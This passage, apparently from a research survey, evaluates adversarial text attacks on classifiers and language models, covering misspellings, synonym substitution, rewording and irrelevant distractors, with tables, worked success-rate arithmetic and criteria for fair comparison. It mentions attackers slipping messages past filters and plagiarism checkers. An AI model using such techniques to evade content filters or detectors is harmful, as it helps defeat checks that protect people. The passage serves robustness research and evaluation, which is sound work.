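| MultiNLI | TextFooler | 61.5% | 1.6% | 0.24 |
| | BERT-Attack | 65.0% | 2.6% | 0.32 |
| | TextBugger | 69.4% | 8.9% | 0.53 |

The curated rates underestimate validity because the automatic filters removed many examples for reasons other than invalidity. The agreement figures are more informative. Annotators agreed much more often about TextBugger's misspellings than about the synonyms from the other two attacks, which suggests that misspellings leave people in less doubt about the right label.

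Researchers also need to check that distractors are irrelevant. The original GSM-Symbolic study added a supposedly irrelevant statement to each maths problem, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Because Apple did not release those problems, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new statements for 945 problems and GPT-5.5 to judge them. GPT-5.5 classed only 117 as irrelevant. It accepted "4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls" in a problem about how many children there are, but rejected a statement giving last month's sale price for an item, which a solver might reasonably use.

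With all 945 statements, the models' accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. With the 117 statements, accuracy fell by zero to two points for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and none of these drops was statistically distinguishable from zero. According to the later study, this is evidence that the models were making a reasonable guess about what the extra information was for.

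That may well be right for many of the statements, but the audit has a weakness. A language model that finds a distractor confusing may class it as relevant, and the audit then removes cases that would have confused other models. A second audit, by Claude Opus, kept 36% of the statements, compared with 12% in the first, and the two auditors agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.32). The result was the same with either set. Human judgements would settle the matter better.

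### From 90% to 54%

Suppose a victim model classifies 1,000 reviews correctly and an attack changes its answer on 900 of them, for a raw success rate of 90%. People then label a random sample of 200 of the successes. They give 120 their original label and 50 the opposite label, and cannot agree about the other 30.

If the sample is typical, 60% of the 900 successes, or 540, are valid. The success rate is then 540 / 1,000, or 54%. With a sample of 200, the margin of error on this rate is about six percentage points either way.

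How researchers treat doubtful cases matters as much as how they sample. If they accept the 30 disputed reviews as valid, the success rate is 0.9 × 0.75, or 67.5%. If they delete the 360 invalid cases from the test instead of counting them as failures, the rate becomes 540 / 640, or 84%. Deleting them is hard to justify, because the attacker tried those reviews and did not produce a usable text.

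A more careful attacker might still succeed more than 54% of the time. The attack stopped as soon as the victim's answer changed, and further searching might have turned some of the 360 invalid texts into valid ones. To find out, researchers have to apply the stricter standard during the search, as Morris and colleagues did, and have people check the results.

### Real attackers can write badly

The right constraints on an attack depend on the attacker's purpose. Someone trying to get a message past a filter may not care whether it reads naturally. Morris and colleagues accept this and give the example of a person distributing an illegal PDF. The readers know that someone has altered the document but do not mind as long as it keeps its meaning. A student trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker, however, needs good grammar.

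This is a good reason to drop the tests of grammar and suspicion for some attackers, but not the test of meaning. A rewritten scam message is useless to the scammer if it no longer asks for money. Roth and colleagues note that letting an attacker replace any word or character with any other is the most effective way to change a model's output, but is very likely to destroy the meaning.

Grammar was not the main obstacle in Morris and colleagues' experiment either. When they removed the grammar checker and kept both similarity limits, success rose by less than two points on every test. An attacker who substitutes synonyms would therefore gain little by ignoring grammar without also loosening the similarity limits, which are meant to preserve meaning. Misspellings would suit an attacker who ignores grammar better, since they usually keep the meaning.

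### Several families against the same models

Few experiments test different families of attack on the same models. *PromptRobust* (2023), an early example with large language models, changed prompts at the level of characters, words, sentences and meaning. It altered the instruction, such as a request to classify a review, but not the review itself. Its results therefore show how sensitive models are to the wording of a task, and may not apply to attacks on the text a model has to judge.

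Adversarial GLUE covers all three families of attack. The table shows the accuracy of five models from 2018 to 2021 after attack, averaged over the tasks in each column. The misspellings come from TextBugger and the synonyms from TextFooler. The rewordings include some generated by SCPN. The distractors are random web addresses and usernames, or empty statements such as "and true is true".

| Model | Misspellings | Synonyms | Rewording | Distractors |
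|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 32.0% | 42.0% | 44.9% | 24.2% |
| RoBERTa | 57.2% | 56.5% | 50.5% | 41.9% |
| T5 | 67.9% | 60.0% | 50.5% | 42.2% |
| ALBERT | 67.6% | 66.7% | 63.8% | 49.1% |
| DeBERTa | 74.9% | 65.1% | 57.4% | 47.2% |

Distractors were the most effective attack on every model, and Wang and colleagues conclude that models are more vulnerable to them than to changes in syntax. The comparison is not quite even, because the first three columns cover five tasks and the last covers four, leaving out the task where a distractor could change whether two questions mean the same thing. Misspellings, synonyms and rewordings also had to fool several models and then pass the human check, while distractors skipped this process on the grounds that they were valid by definition.

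The table is better suited to comparing models, since all five face the same examples within each column. The ranking still depends on the attack, as DeBERTa is the most robust to misspellings and ALBERT is the most robust to the other three. BERT and RoBERTa are also at a disadvantage, because Wang and colleagues chose many of the examples because they had succeeded against other versions of those two models.

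Recent experiments mostly test one family of attack at a time. For example, three studies from 2026 tested Llama-3.1-8B, one with keyboard errors, one with paraphrases and one with added medical sentences. They used different questions and different measures, so their figures don't show which kind of change harms the model most. Gidatkar and colleagues' experiment doesn't compare families either, since both of its attacks replace words.

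The size of the change is the hardest factor to match across concatenation, edit and paraphrase attacks, because any limit measured in words or letters favors one type over another. Human ratings of meaning are a fairer measure because people can apply them to all three.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A comparison of two attacks is fair if the following are the same for both:

- **The victim.** This includes its version, its training for the task and settings such as temperature. It should also do the task well before the attack.
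- **The task.** The definition of an error belongs here, because turning entailment into contradiction is harder than producing any wrong label.
- **The inputs.** In Xu and colleagues' tests of one type of classifier, TextFooler lowered accuracy by 29 points on short film reviews by changing a single word in each. The same limit cost 10 points on Yelp reviews of up to 50 words and 4 points on those of up to 200.
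- **The access.** An attack that reads probabilities has an advantage over one that sees only labels.
- **The queries.** The total should include any that the attacker spends on a substitute model or on training, which RL-ATTACK's 15 or 16 per text leave out. If an attack may try several altered versions of an input, the unaltered input needs the same number of tries.
- **The size of the change.** A percentage of words should refer to the same stretch of text, such as the hypothesis alone or the whole sentence pair.
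- **Validity checked by people.** They should label a random sample of each attack's successes, mixed with unaltered texts, and answer the same question about all of them.
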